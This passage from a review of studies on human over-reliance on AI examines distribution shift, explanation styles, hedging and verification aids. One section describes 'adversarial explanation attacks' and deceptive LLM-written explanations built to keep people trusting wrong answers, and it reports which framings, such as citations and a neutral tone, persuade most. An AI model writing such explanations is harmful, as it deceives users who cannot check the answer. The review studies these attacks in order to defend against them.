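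For biographies, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases, usually by less than 2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt unsure about such short texts and relied on the classifier, whereas longer texts made them confident enough to overrule it. But the unaided group, who saw no predictions, also matched more of the classifier's correct predictions on short biographies. People's higher accuracy on short biographies must therefore explain at least part of the pattern.

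### Static and interactive explanations

The static explanations used colour to highlight the facts or words that mattered most to the prediction. The interactive ones also let people edit a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

Interactive explanations didn't improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions, on either familiar or unfamiliar cases. The median time for the experiment was about 12 minutes with them, compared with 7 in the other conditions. People who used them while judging defendants were significantly more likely to call the help useful than people who saw static explanations, but there was no significant difference for biographies.

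In a survey afterwards, participants in the defendant tasks named the three facts that influenced them most. In the ICPSR task, those who had used the interactive version at any stage chose age and type of offence more often and prior convictions less often, even though prior convictions were among the three facts most closely related to the outcome. In the COMPAS task, they chose race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that letting people experiment with a model may reinforce their biases, though race was one of the more predictive facts in the COMPAS data.

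Interactive explanations also don't show whether the classifier has any basis for its prediction, which matters especially on unfamiliar cases. A user can move the age slider from 40 to 19 and see the prediction change, but the display looks equally authoritative at both settings, even though the training data included nobody under 25. Liu and colleagues suggest showing users how similar a case is to the training data.

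As in the fact-checking experiment with ChatGPT, no group saw predictions without an explanation, so the results only compare two kinds of explanation.

### People compare the system with themselves

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people adjusted their reliance in the wrong direction, relying more on a model for out-of-domain cases than for in-domain ones. According to *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), this happened because people believed that they themselves did worse on the unfamiliar cases.

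That belief may well be accurate, and relying on help when a task gets harder is often sensible. Someone who wants to be right should adopt the system's answer to a case $x$ when

$$\Pr(\text{system is right} \mid x) > \Pr(\text{person is right} \mid x)$$

Distribution shift can make both people and the system less accurate, but people have much better evidence about their own accuracy. They notice that they are unsure. Unless something indicates that the system is also less accurate, they may keep assuming it is as accurate as usual.

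A person can judge their own ability perfectly and still rely more on a classifier just as its advice gets worse. In the ICPSR data, unaided people were right 55.9% of the time on younger defendants and the classifier 55.0%, so it had no advantage. But a person who correctly sensed their own drop to 55.9%, and still believed the classifier was right 68.4% of the time, would think it had a lead of 12.5 points, which is larger than its real lead of 7.5 points on older defendants. In COMPAS, the same reasoning gives an imagined lead of 11.0 points when the real one was 1.6.

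Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people don't know the right answers, they judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This is a reasonable check on familiar cases, but a model can do well on those and badly on others. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Papenmeier in which people thought a system was more accurate when its mistakes fell on hard cases than when they fell on easy ones. People could therefore keep overestimating a model whose errors are concentrated on cases they also find difficult.

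People don't always rely on a system more when a task is harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Parkes in which people's reliance rose with how difficult a task felt, not with its objective complexity. In a study by Cao and Huang, people looked at a system's recommendations for longer on harder tasks but didn't agree with them more.

People can also misjudge their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) grouped participants by whether they had underestimated, accurately estimated or overestimated their score on a first set of logical reasoning questions. The table gives each group's average accuracy and two measures of appropriate reliance. One measure covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the system's was right, and the other covers the reverse.

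| Estimate of own score | Accuracy | Switched to the system's right answer | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Accurate | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Too high | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

People who overrated themselves often refused advice that would have helped them, which fits the idea that people compare their own ability with the adviser's. But they were also bad at sticking with their own right answers, which overrating themselves should have made easier. Low ability probably explains part of this. Someone with a low score has more room to overestimate it, so the group that overrated itself probably included many people who were poor at the task and at judging advice about it.

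### Explanations help least on hard decisions

Explanations could correct the comparison by exposing bad reasons. Zhang and colleagues tested when this happens, using the same five professions as Liu and colleagues. Their classifier, another simple linear model, was 89% accurate on its test set, and they used LIME to choose which words to highlight. All 200 participants saw the predictions, but only 97 saw the highlighting.

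The researchers selected 14 biographies that the classifier had labelled wrongly. In a pilot test, 12 volunteers judged them without the classifier's help, and for each biography most preferred a different answer from the classifier's. A participant in the main experiment who agreed with the classifier on one of these biographies was therefore more likely to be over-relying on it than agreeing by coincidence.

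To measure how hard each decision was, the researchers had participants label some of the biographies without any help. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

where 0.2 is the lowest possible value of $a$ with five professions. If everyone agrees, $d$ is 0. If 60% choose the same answer, it is 0.5, and if people spread evenly over the five professions, it is 1. The score measures how much people disagree, not how often they are wrong, so a biography that misleads everyone in the same way counts as easy.

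Each participant then judged 19 biographies with the help of the classifier, which was wrong on five of them. Highlighting reduced overreliance on easy decisions, but the benefit disappeared as decisions got harder. On the hardest ones, highlighting may have increased overreliance. The researchers had expected highlighting to make no difference on easy decisions, where people could manage without the classifier. There is less evidence for hard decisions, because most of the biographies had scores between 0.4 and 0.5 and none scored above 0.66.

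Someone who already thinks a biography describes a surgeon can see that the highlighted words are poor reasons for "teacher", but a reader torn between "surgeon" and "physician" may find that the words make either answer look reasonable. Chen, Liao and colleagues interviewed people with weak intuitions, who behaved much like the undecided reader.

However, distribution shift does not always make a task harder for people. The short biographies in the earlier experiment were unfamiliar to the classifier, yet unaided people did better on them. Highlighting might help in such cases. The younger defendants were harder for both people and the classifier, and the results from Munich suggest that explaining the prediction would do little good there.

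The kind of difficulty also matters. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance on the system in harder mazes when they made its answer easy to check. Tracing a proposed route through a large maze takes more effort but shows whether it reaches the exit, whereas more effort doesn't help someone identify the right profession from a biography that fits two equally well.

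### Telling people about the limits

A more direct remedy is to tell users when an input is unlike the training data. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) did this for medical models that classified images and motion data, not text. Participants saw the model's output with or without a score based on how much the input differed from the training data.

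The score raised participants' ratings of trustworthiness, with a medium-sized effect ($r = 0.393$). More usefully, people became more willing to make a medical decision when a positive result came with a high score, and less willing when it came with a low one. They also learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, most successfully with images and least with motion data, which are harder for people to interpret. Much workplace text may be closer to motion data, because readers can't easily see what makes a contract or medical note unusual for a model.

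A warning may not stop people from relying on a wrong recommendation. In another experiment that did not use text, *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when they knew a lot about machine learning or learned that the system's confidence was low. Four kinds of information about the system all increased trust in its recommendations. A warning based on a model's own confidence may also never appear, because confidence can stay high on unfamiliar text.

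*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether debugging an AI system would help people estimate its reliability better and rely on it more appropriately. In the study, which had 234 participants, debugging meant examining the system's performance critically.

The exercise made people rely on the system less, but not more appropriately. Seeing the system's weaknesses early may have put them off its advice in general. That could still prevent some harm if most later cases were unfamiliar and the system did badly on them. When familiar and unfamiliar cases are mixed, general distrust also leads people to reject correct advice. People need to learn where the system fails, which is harder to teach than the fact that it fails.

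### Unfamiliar questions for an LLM

Unfamiliar inputs are even harder for users to recognize with an LLM. Someone told that a classifier was trained on older defendants could work out that it might do badly on a 19-year-old, but few users could say which questions lie outside an LLM's training data. An LLM can also answer an obscure question fluently, so the style of the answer may not show that the subject is unfamiliar.

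Kim and colleagues' experiment with the invented assistant Theta comes close to this situation, but the researchers chose questions because they were hard for people, not because they were unfamiliar to an LLM, and included no easy questions for comparison. People often accepted Theta's wrong answers, which fits the idea that they rely on a system when they are unsure of themselves, but the experiment doesn't test that idea.

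A proper test would vary how hard questions are for people separately from how hard they are for the LLM. Residents of a small town could answer questions about its bus routes that an LLM probably can't, while a famous theorem in algebra is familiar to an LLM and hard for most people. A little-known local by-law is likely to be hard for both. If people mainly judge the system by comparing its knowledge with their own, they should reject wrong answers about the bus routes and accept many wrong answers about the by-law, even if the LLM is equally unreliable on both.

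## Can a persuasive explanation keep people trusting a wrong answer?

An attacker can try to keep people believing a model's wrong answer by changing only the explanation. Most attacks instead change the model's input or training so that it gives a wrong answer. Tests of robust accuracy can't detect an attack on the explanation, because the answer stays the same. The attacker might be a supplier with a product to sell, or someone who has gained control of the software that writes the explanations.

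### A biased model with a respectable explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a version of this question with a conventional classifier that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a classifier should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often approved past jail terms and missed court dates.

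The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender but ignoring past jail terms and missed court dates. It was right in 83.3% of test cases. They also produced three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that imitated its outputs but mentioned different facts. The classifier was itself a set of readable rules. Each of 41 students saw either those rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

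| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agrees with the classifier | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

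All four groups judged the same classifier. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a difference as large as 9.1% against 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students also knew that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

The explanations' fidelity was above 97% for all three, so it could not have alerted people to the problem. ROPE's designers worried about explanations that match a model's outputs by using a different but closely related feature. In real data, for example, a postcode can often stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this kind of substitution can happen even with perfect fidelity.

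This experiment concerns students' approval of a whole model, most of whose predictions were right. The explanations hid the model's reasons for its predictions, and students did not have to accept or reject any particular prediction. Rules fitted to a classifier are also far less flexible than the prose of an LLM, which can write an argument for almost any answer.

### Explanations that defend wrong answers

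Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied individual answers from an LLM. They use the term "adversarial explanation attack" for shaping an explanation so that people keep trusting an incorrect answer. Their model of the situation is

$$x \to (\hat{y}, e) \to y_h$$

where $x$ is the question, $\hat{y}$ the system's answer, $e$ the explanation and $y_h$ the person's decision. The attacker controls only $e$.

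The researchers recruited 205 participants from a US university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, each with an answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers varied the kind of reasoning in the explanations (such as an analogy or a series of steps), the kind of evidence, the tone and the visual layout.

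Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations. Smaller LLMs checked that each one had the intended features and rated how convincing it was, and the researchers then reviewed them and removed the weakest. Participants therefore saw the more convincing explanations, as they might if a careful attacker had chosen them.

For one sample question, the system answered that the epiglottis moves up to keep food out of the larynx during swallowing. This is wrong, because the epiglottis folds down. The explanation aptly compared the epiglottis to a lid over the airway and named a well-known physiology textbook.

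Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating. Fan and colleagues then calculated what they call the trust miscalibration gap. For a question $q$ and a way of framing the explanation $s$, it is

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\right] - \mathbb{E}_u\left[T(u,q,e_B(q))\right]$$

where $T$ is the rating from participant $u$, $e_A$ is the explanation for the wrong answer and $e_B$ is the explanation for the right one. People whose trust is well calibrated would produce a large negative gap, because they would trust wrong answers much less. A gap of zero means that their trust doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and a positive gap means that they trust the wrong ones more.

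| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Share of ratings of right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Prior knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| General trust or distrust of AI | 14.4% | 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | 0.05 |

People trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones when they said they had judged by the explanation, but they trusted right answers much more when they said they had used their own knowledge.

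### Is the trust really equal?

Fan and colleagues treat the similarity of two ratings, 4.53 and 4.59, as their main result and say that a positive gap emerges. By their own formula, the gap in that comparison is slightly negative. It is more clearly negative across all the ratings, where wrong answers scored 0.37 points lower than right ones (about 4.4 against 4.8). This difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but only weakly.

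The difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.253$), but that doesn't prove that trust was equal. To support a claim of equality, researchers decide in advance what size of difference is negligible, then show that all the plausible values fall below that limit. The study set no such limit. Its 95% confidence interval still suggests that any difference was small, running from 0.05 points in favour of wrong answers to 0.18 in favour of right ones on a seven-point scale. The calculation accounts for each person giving many ratings, but not for some questions having more tempting wrong answers than others, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

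A more serious problem is that the comparison includes only people who said they had judged by the explanation, and they gave that reason after seeing the answer. Suppose half of the participants don't know the subject, so they rely on the explanation and rate every answer 4.5. The other half know the subject, rate right answers 6 and wrong answers 3, and say that they used their knowledge. Trust in right and wrong answers is then equal among the people who relied on the explanation, even though the averages for all participants are 5.25 and 3.75. This equality shows only that people who couldn't check the answer didn't detect the error.

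The selection could also have the opposite effect and widen the difference among people who judged by the explanation. The option that the researchers count as prior knowledge read "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation". Someone who knew that the system was wrong might instead have said that the explanation was unconvincing, and their low rating would then have counted towards this group. The comparison over all the ratings avoids both problems, so 0.37 is a better summary than 0.06.

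Neither figure shows how much trust the framing preserved. If the right answers had plain explanations, as the formula assumes, the gap combines two effects:

$$\Delta T = \left(\bar{T}_{\text{wrong, framed}} - \bar{T}_{\text{wrong, plain}}\right) + \left(\bar{T}_{\text{wrong, plain}} - \bar{T}_{\text{right, plain}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the framing and the second is the effect of the error. Suppose right answers average 4.8 and framed wrong answers average 4.4. The framing added one point of trust if wrong answers with plain explanations would have averaged 3.4, and none if they would have averaged 4.4, but the gap is −0.4 either way.

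In the description of the experiment, the right and wrong answers use the same templates. If that is accurate, only the correctness of the answer changed, and the gap doesn't measure the effect of framing. Comparing framed and plain explanations of the same wrong answers would separate the effect of framing from that of correctness.

The study also measured ratings rather than reliance. The question on the sample screen was how much people trusted the explanation, but the formula uses their response as a measure of willingness to rely on the answer. A reader might give a clear explanation a 5 and still reject its conclusion. Participants didn't have to use the answer to make a decision, and the design attached no consequences to mistakes.

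The evidence is still worrying because people trusted well-presented arguments for wrong answers only slightly less than arguments for right answers, and their average trust in the wrong ones was above the middle of the scale. In about two-thirds of cases, people said they had judged by the explanation, even though it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

### Hard questions and impressive evidence

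The averages also don't show the large differences between questions. The researchers sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty, using scores from GPT-4o. The table gives the average ratings, some of them calculated from the published regression.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
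| High | 4.73 | 4.53 | 0.20 |

People distrusted wrong answers to easy questions, but they trusted wrong answers to the hardest questions slightly more than right ones ($p = 0.009$). This fits the idea that people defer to an explanation when they can't check the answer. Part of the reversal occurs because people trusted right answers less as questions got harder, perhaps because the right answer to a hard question often looks less natural than a tempting wrong one.

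Results varied as much by subject as by difficulty level. Wrong answers scored 0.34 points higher than right ones in biology and health, and 0.51 higher in business. They scored between 1.03 and 1.29 points lower in mathematics, in law and social science, and in politics and history. Fan and colleagues suggest that factual fields are more vulnerable because explanations in those fields can sound authoritative. But history is also a factual field, so the choice of questions may matter as much as the subject.

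In nearly every subject, explanations that cited sources or statistics earned more trust than those that relied on general reasoning. In mathematics and logic, formal derivations did about as well as citations. A neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or sympathy. The researchers conclude that the most persuasive explanations resemble ordinary expert communication, which would make them hard to recognise by style alone.

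Sources had the opposite effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, lowering acceptance of wrong answers. The sources were links to real, relevant pages that people could open. A citation inside an explanation may be inaccurate or irrelevant, and it can make the explanation seem authoritative without giving the reader anything to check.

The finding about evidence in general is more reliable than the study's ranking of particular combinations. The four dimensions allow 126 combinations, with an average of about 45 ratings of wrong answers each. Individual ratings varied by nearly two points around the average, so chance alone would put some combinations well ahead of others. The top combination's gap of 0.91 is therefore probably an overestimate.

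### Who is vulnerable, and for how long

Fan and colleagues name younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable. The gap was only −0.14 among 18- to 24-year-olds, compared with −0.48 to −1.07 in the older groups, which supports the claim about age. The −1.07 comes from just five people aged 65 or over. People without a bachelor's degree also distinguished less between right and wrong answers than graduates did.

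The claim about existing trust is weaker. People who strongly trusted AI rated their trust in right answers at 5.78 and in wrong answers at 4.61. This was the largest drop of any group in that comparison, so by the study's own measure they were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. They trusted wrong answers more than sceptics did, but less than people who "somewhat" trusted AI, whose rating was 4.80. Very few participants strongly trusted AI.

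Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The study also reports that trust fell to nearly 2 after people had detected ten attacks in a row, but it counts any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection. Someone who has given ten low ratings is likely to give another, whether or not the earlier explanations changed their attitude. The gradual decline over the session is better evidence that experience makes people more cautious, but it is small.

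### False headlines, with and without reasons

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what an explanation adds to a wrong answer by showing some people the answer without one. Each of the 589 American participants rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI system then gave its verdict, and the person could revise the rating.

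About half of the system's verdicts were deceptive, meaning the system labeled a true headline false or a false one true. One group of participants saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw a short explanation of each. GPT-3 wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines, and the researchers selected them for quality. The honest and deceptive explanations were similar in length, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, so these features are unlikely to account for differences in their effects.

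The table gives the reported effects on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Deceptive verdict alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 ($p = 0.009$) |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 ($p = 0.0001$) |

A deceptive explanation therefore made a wrong verdict more convincing, but the verdict itself accounted for about 70% of the combined effect on both kinds of headline.

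The statistical model treats the 11,780 ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them and they all cover the same 28 headlines. This makes the $p$-values smaller than they should be, especially for the 0.32. But the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the effect has the expected direction for both true and false headlines.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, moving people's ratings by an extra 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This comparison wasn't preregistered, and the scale may have favoured deception. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings tend to be right, deceptive explanations have more room to change them. The result shows that deceptive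 explanations can change minds, but not that they are inherently more convincing than honest ones.

### When the argument doesn't hold together

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after an invalid explanation than after a valid one ($p = 0.02$). Since the researchers used roughly equal numbers of each, an average effect of 0.32 would correspond to about 0.5 for valid explanations and 0.15 for invalid ones. People seem to have noticed at least some of the bad arguments, just as they noticed some of Theta's accidental contradictions.

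An attacker can avoid this weakness by using valid arguments with false premises, which a reader who can't check the facts won't catch by checking the logic. Participants also took a short test of careful thinking, which measured whether they resist the first answer that comes to mind. Their scores made no significant difference to how much deceptive verdicts or explanations affected them.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Fan and colleagues found a large benefit of prior knowledge, but they measured whether people were confident about a particular answer rather than how much people said they knew about a topic, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A person can know a good deal about politics without knowing whether one reported event took place.

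### How well does the effect replicate?

An earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports the same effects for the same headlines. It describes the same experiment, so it isn't a replication. It also includes 610 more participants, who judged trivia, but its main results concern the headlines.

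MIT Media Lab's project page for *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* lists another paper whose title describes deceptive systems that give explanations as "just as convincing as honest" ones. That is a weaker claim than "more convincing", and it isn't independent support because it comes from the same project.

In the experiment with Theta, an independent test of a closely related question, explanations also raised acceptance of wrong answers, but the increase was small enough that it could have been chance. People already accepted most of the wrong answers without an explanation, which left less room for an increase. They also had to settle on an answer, whereas people reading headlines could move a slider part of the way. The results of both experiments point in the same direction, but the headline study gives much firmer evidence that the effect exists, and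 neither tested how long it lasts.

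## What helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

A persuasive explanation can keep people believing a wrong answer, but designers can also use the material beside an answer to make people doubt it or check it. When doubt leads people to accept fewer wrong answers, they often accept fewer right ones too. Whether doubt helps overall depends on how often the model is right, which distribution shift can change.

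### When caution pays

Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 40% and acceptance of right answers from 95% to 85%. Suppose also that people who reject an answer work out their own and are right half the time. The table shows the number of correct decisions per 100 questions.

| | Right answers accepted | Right after rejecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 80% accurate, no warning | 76 | 5 | 81 |
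| Model 80% accurate, warning | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Model 50% accurate, no warning | 47.5 | 8.75 | 56.25 |
| Model 50% accurate, warning | 42.5 | 18.75 | 61.25 |

The warning leads to five more correct decisions per 100 on data that lowers the model's accuracy to 50%, but one fewer per 100 on familiar data. A developer who tested it only on familiar data might therefore drop it.

If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $q$ is the chance that people are right after rejecting an answer, and $\Delta r$ and $\Delta w$ are the falls in acceptance of right and wrong answers, the warning helps when

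$$(1-a)\,q\,\Delta w > a\,(1-q)\,\Delta r$$

With the figures above, the warning helps only if the model's accuracy is below 75%. But shift can make questions harder for people too. If they are right only a quarter of the time after rejecting an answer, the threshold drops to 50%, and the warning no longer helps even with the weaker model. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does more harm than rejecting a right one, caution is worthwhile at higher accuracies too.

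### Wording that expresses uncertainty

The simplest warning is a hedge at the start of the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, and a fourth group had no assistant. The researchers took the assistant's answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with small changes, and four of the eight were wrong. In two of the groups with the assistant, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

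The table comes from an exploratory analysis. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from people's accuracy, because when the assistant gets a yes-or-no question wrong, anyone who also gets it wrong has given the same answer.

| Group and answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Assistant that never hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
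| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones. Over all eight questions, people's accuracy was 63.9% when the assistant didn't hedge and 72.8% when it hedged in the first person, a significant difference. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was 67.9%, not significantly higher than without hedges. People without the assistant did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the assistant was wrong half the time.

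Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

Hedging answers at random helps people only if the model's accuracy is low enough. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the model's answer gives the right one only when the model is wrong, so a hedge helps when $(1-a)\Delta w > a\Delta r$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $\Delta w$ and $\Delta r$ are the increases in how often people reject wrong and right answers. By that rule, the first-person hedge would help below an accuracy of about 74% and the impersonal one below about 57%. These thresholds are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain, but they suggest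 that random hedging would do more harm than good with a model that is right 90% of the time. For hedges to help with a model that accurate, they would have to appear mainly on its wrong answers.

That requires a confidence signal that stays reliable on unfamiliar text, and the experiment did not test one. A model's confidence can stay high under distribution shift or attack, so the hedge could be missing where people need it most. Its absence could even reassure them, although the impersonal group accepted unhedged wrong answers no more often than people who never saw hedges.

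First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the assistant again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). Impersonal hedges did not, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to prefer them, even though they protect users less.

Another option is to highlight the uncertain parts of an answer. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes mixed results. When people used an LLM to research cars, highlighting the tokens it had given a low probability more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the LLM was wrong. The same kind of highlighting did not help programmers, who did better when the highlights marked code they would probably need to edit. A token can have a low probability just because there were several good ways to write the line.

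### Background needed to check an answer

Someone who doubts an answer still needs a way to check it. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, studied questions that need two facts from different Wikipedia articles. One question asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph that confirms she was in the film but doesn't mention that she is Swedish. A second paragraph supplies this background, so a reader can see that the answer is wrong.

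The study used a BERT model and analysed responses from 95 people. Each person judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One group saw no background, and others saw the relevant paragraph every time. A mixed group sometimes got a paragraph on the same topic that did not help answer the question.

| Background | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 61% |
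| Always relevant | 88% | 47% |
| Mixed group, relevant paragraph | 93% | 53% |
| Mixed group, irrelevant paragraph | 74% | 60% |

Showing people relevant background reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 14 percentage points and barely changed their acceptance of right ones. Unlike hedging at random, an intervention with this effect helps at any level of model accuracy. The share of answers that people judged correctly rose only from 73% to 77%, partly because few of the answers were wrong, and the rise could be due to chance ($p = 0.14$). Highlighting the key sentences did not improve the results further.

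Among people with background, average confidence in mistaken judgments also rose, from 3.55 to 3.89 out of 5. Goyal and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold because they ran many tests, and this result ($p = 0.03$) did not meet it. If the effect is real, people who make mistakes despite having background may be less likely to look further.

Background comes from outside the model, so it can expose an error even when the model is completely confident. People also see it without clicking, whereas most people in the experiment with Theta never opened a source. But here the relevant paragraphs came from a dataset whose creators had already marked them. A working system has to find them itself, which may be harder on unfamiliar topics.

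Bad retrieval could make people worse at judging answers. When people in the mixed group saw an irrelevant paragraph, they judged 65% of answers correctly, compared with 73% in the group with no background. Most of the drop came from people rejecting right answers, perhaps because they took the lack of confirmation as a bad sign. The study didn't test misleading paragraphs planted by an attacker.

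### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words in a film review that influenced a classifier doesn't let people verify that its label is right.

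Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier experiments that tested whether people and the system together did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the system's answer and confidence without an explanation had achieved the same. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves. The classification would be more convincing if someone who did not know the results had made it.

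On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The marked route is useful even if the model found the exit another way. Faithfulness may still matter to a developer who wants to predict how the model will behave on new data, a use that Fok and Weld leave out of their argument.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain why people often don't check even when they could. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

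$$(1-p)\,B > c$$

where $p$ is how likely the person thinks the system is to be right, $B$ is the value of avoiding a mistake and $c$ is the cost of checking. With a 50-cent reward and a system that is right 80% of the time, a perfect check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. With a one-cent reward, it is worth a fifth of a cent.

A test of the account used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated system named one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation. When the answer was wrong, the explanation always showed a route through a wall.

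- A highlighted route made no credible difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which measured 50 by 50 squares.
- Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, presumably because following them took too much work.
- When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, people never accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version.
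- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

The main comparisons cover only wrong answers. In the largest mazes, though, overall accuracy was also higher when the route was highlighted, so people weren't simply rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong.

People can see a maze's walls even when the maze is unfamiliar to the model, so checking an answer against the walls is better suited to distribution shift than relying on the model's hedging. However, the experiments did not test distribution shift, and their simulated explanations always exposed the error. An LLM's argument for a wrong answer may contain no visible fault. For text, the closest equivalent to checking the walls is checking against something an attacker doesn't control, such as the original document or a calculation the reader can repeat.

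Distribution shift can also lead people to check too little. If the system's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, checking the answer to a 50-cent question becomes worth up to 25 cents, but someone who hasn't noticed the fall will still value the check at 10 cents.

Helena Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques that make checking an AI's answer much easier than doing the task. Time pressure makes checking even harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. That evidence reflects past performance, so distribution shift can make it out of date.

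### Assistance that adapts to trust

If people's trust in a system affects whether they check its answers, the system could step in when that trust is very high or very low. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on laypeople answering school science questions and on doctors diagnosing invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the system's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

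These ratings predicted what doctors did next. When their first diagnosis differed from the system's, doctors switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the system's right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive system therefore showed an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Each type of explanation reduced the error it targeted. Showing the same explanations every time generally worked less well, perhaps because people saw more misleading ones or stopped reading them.

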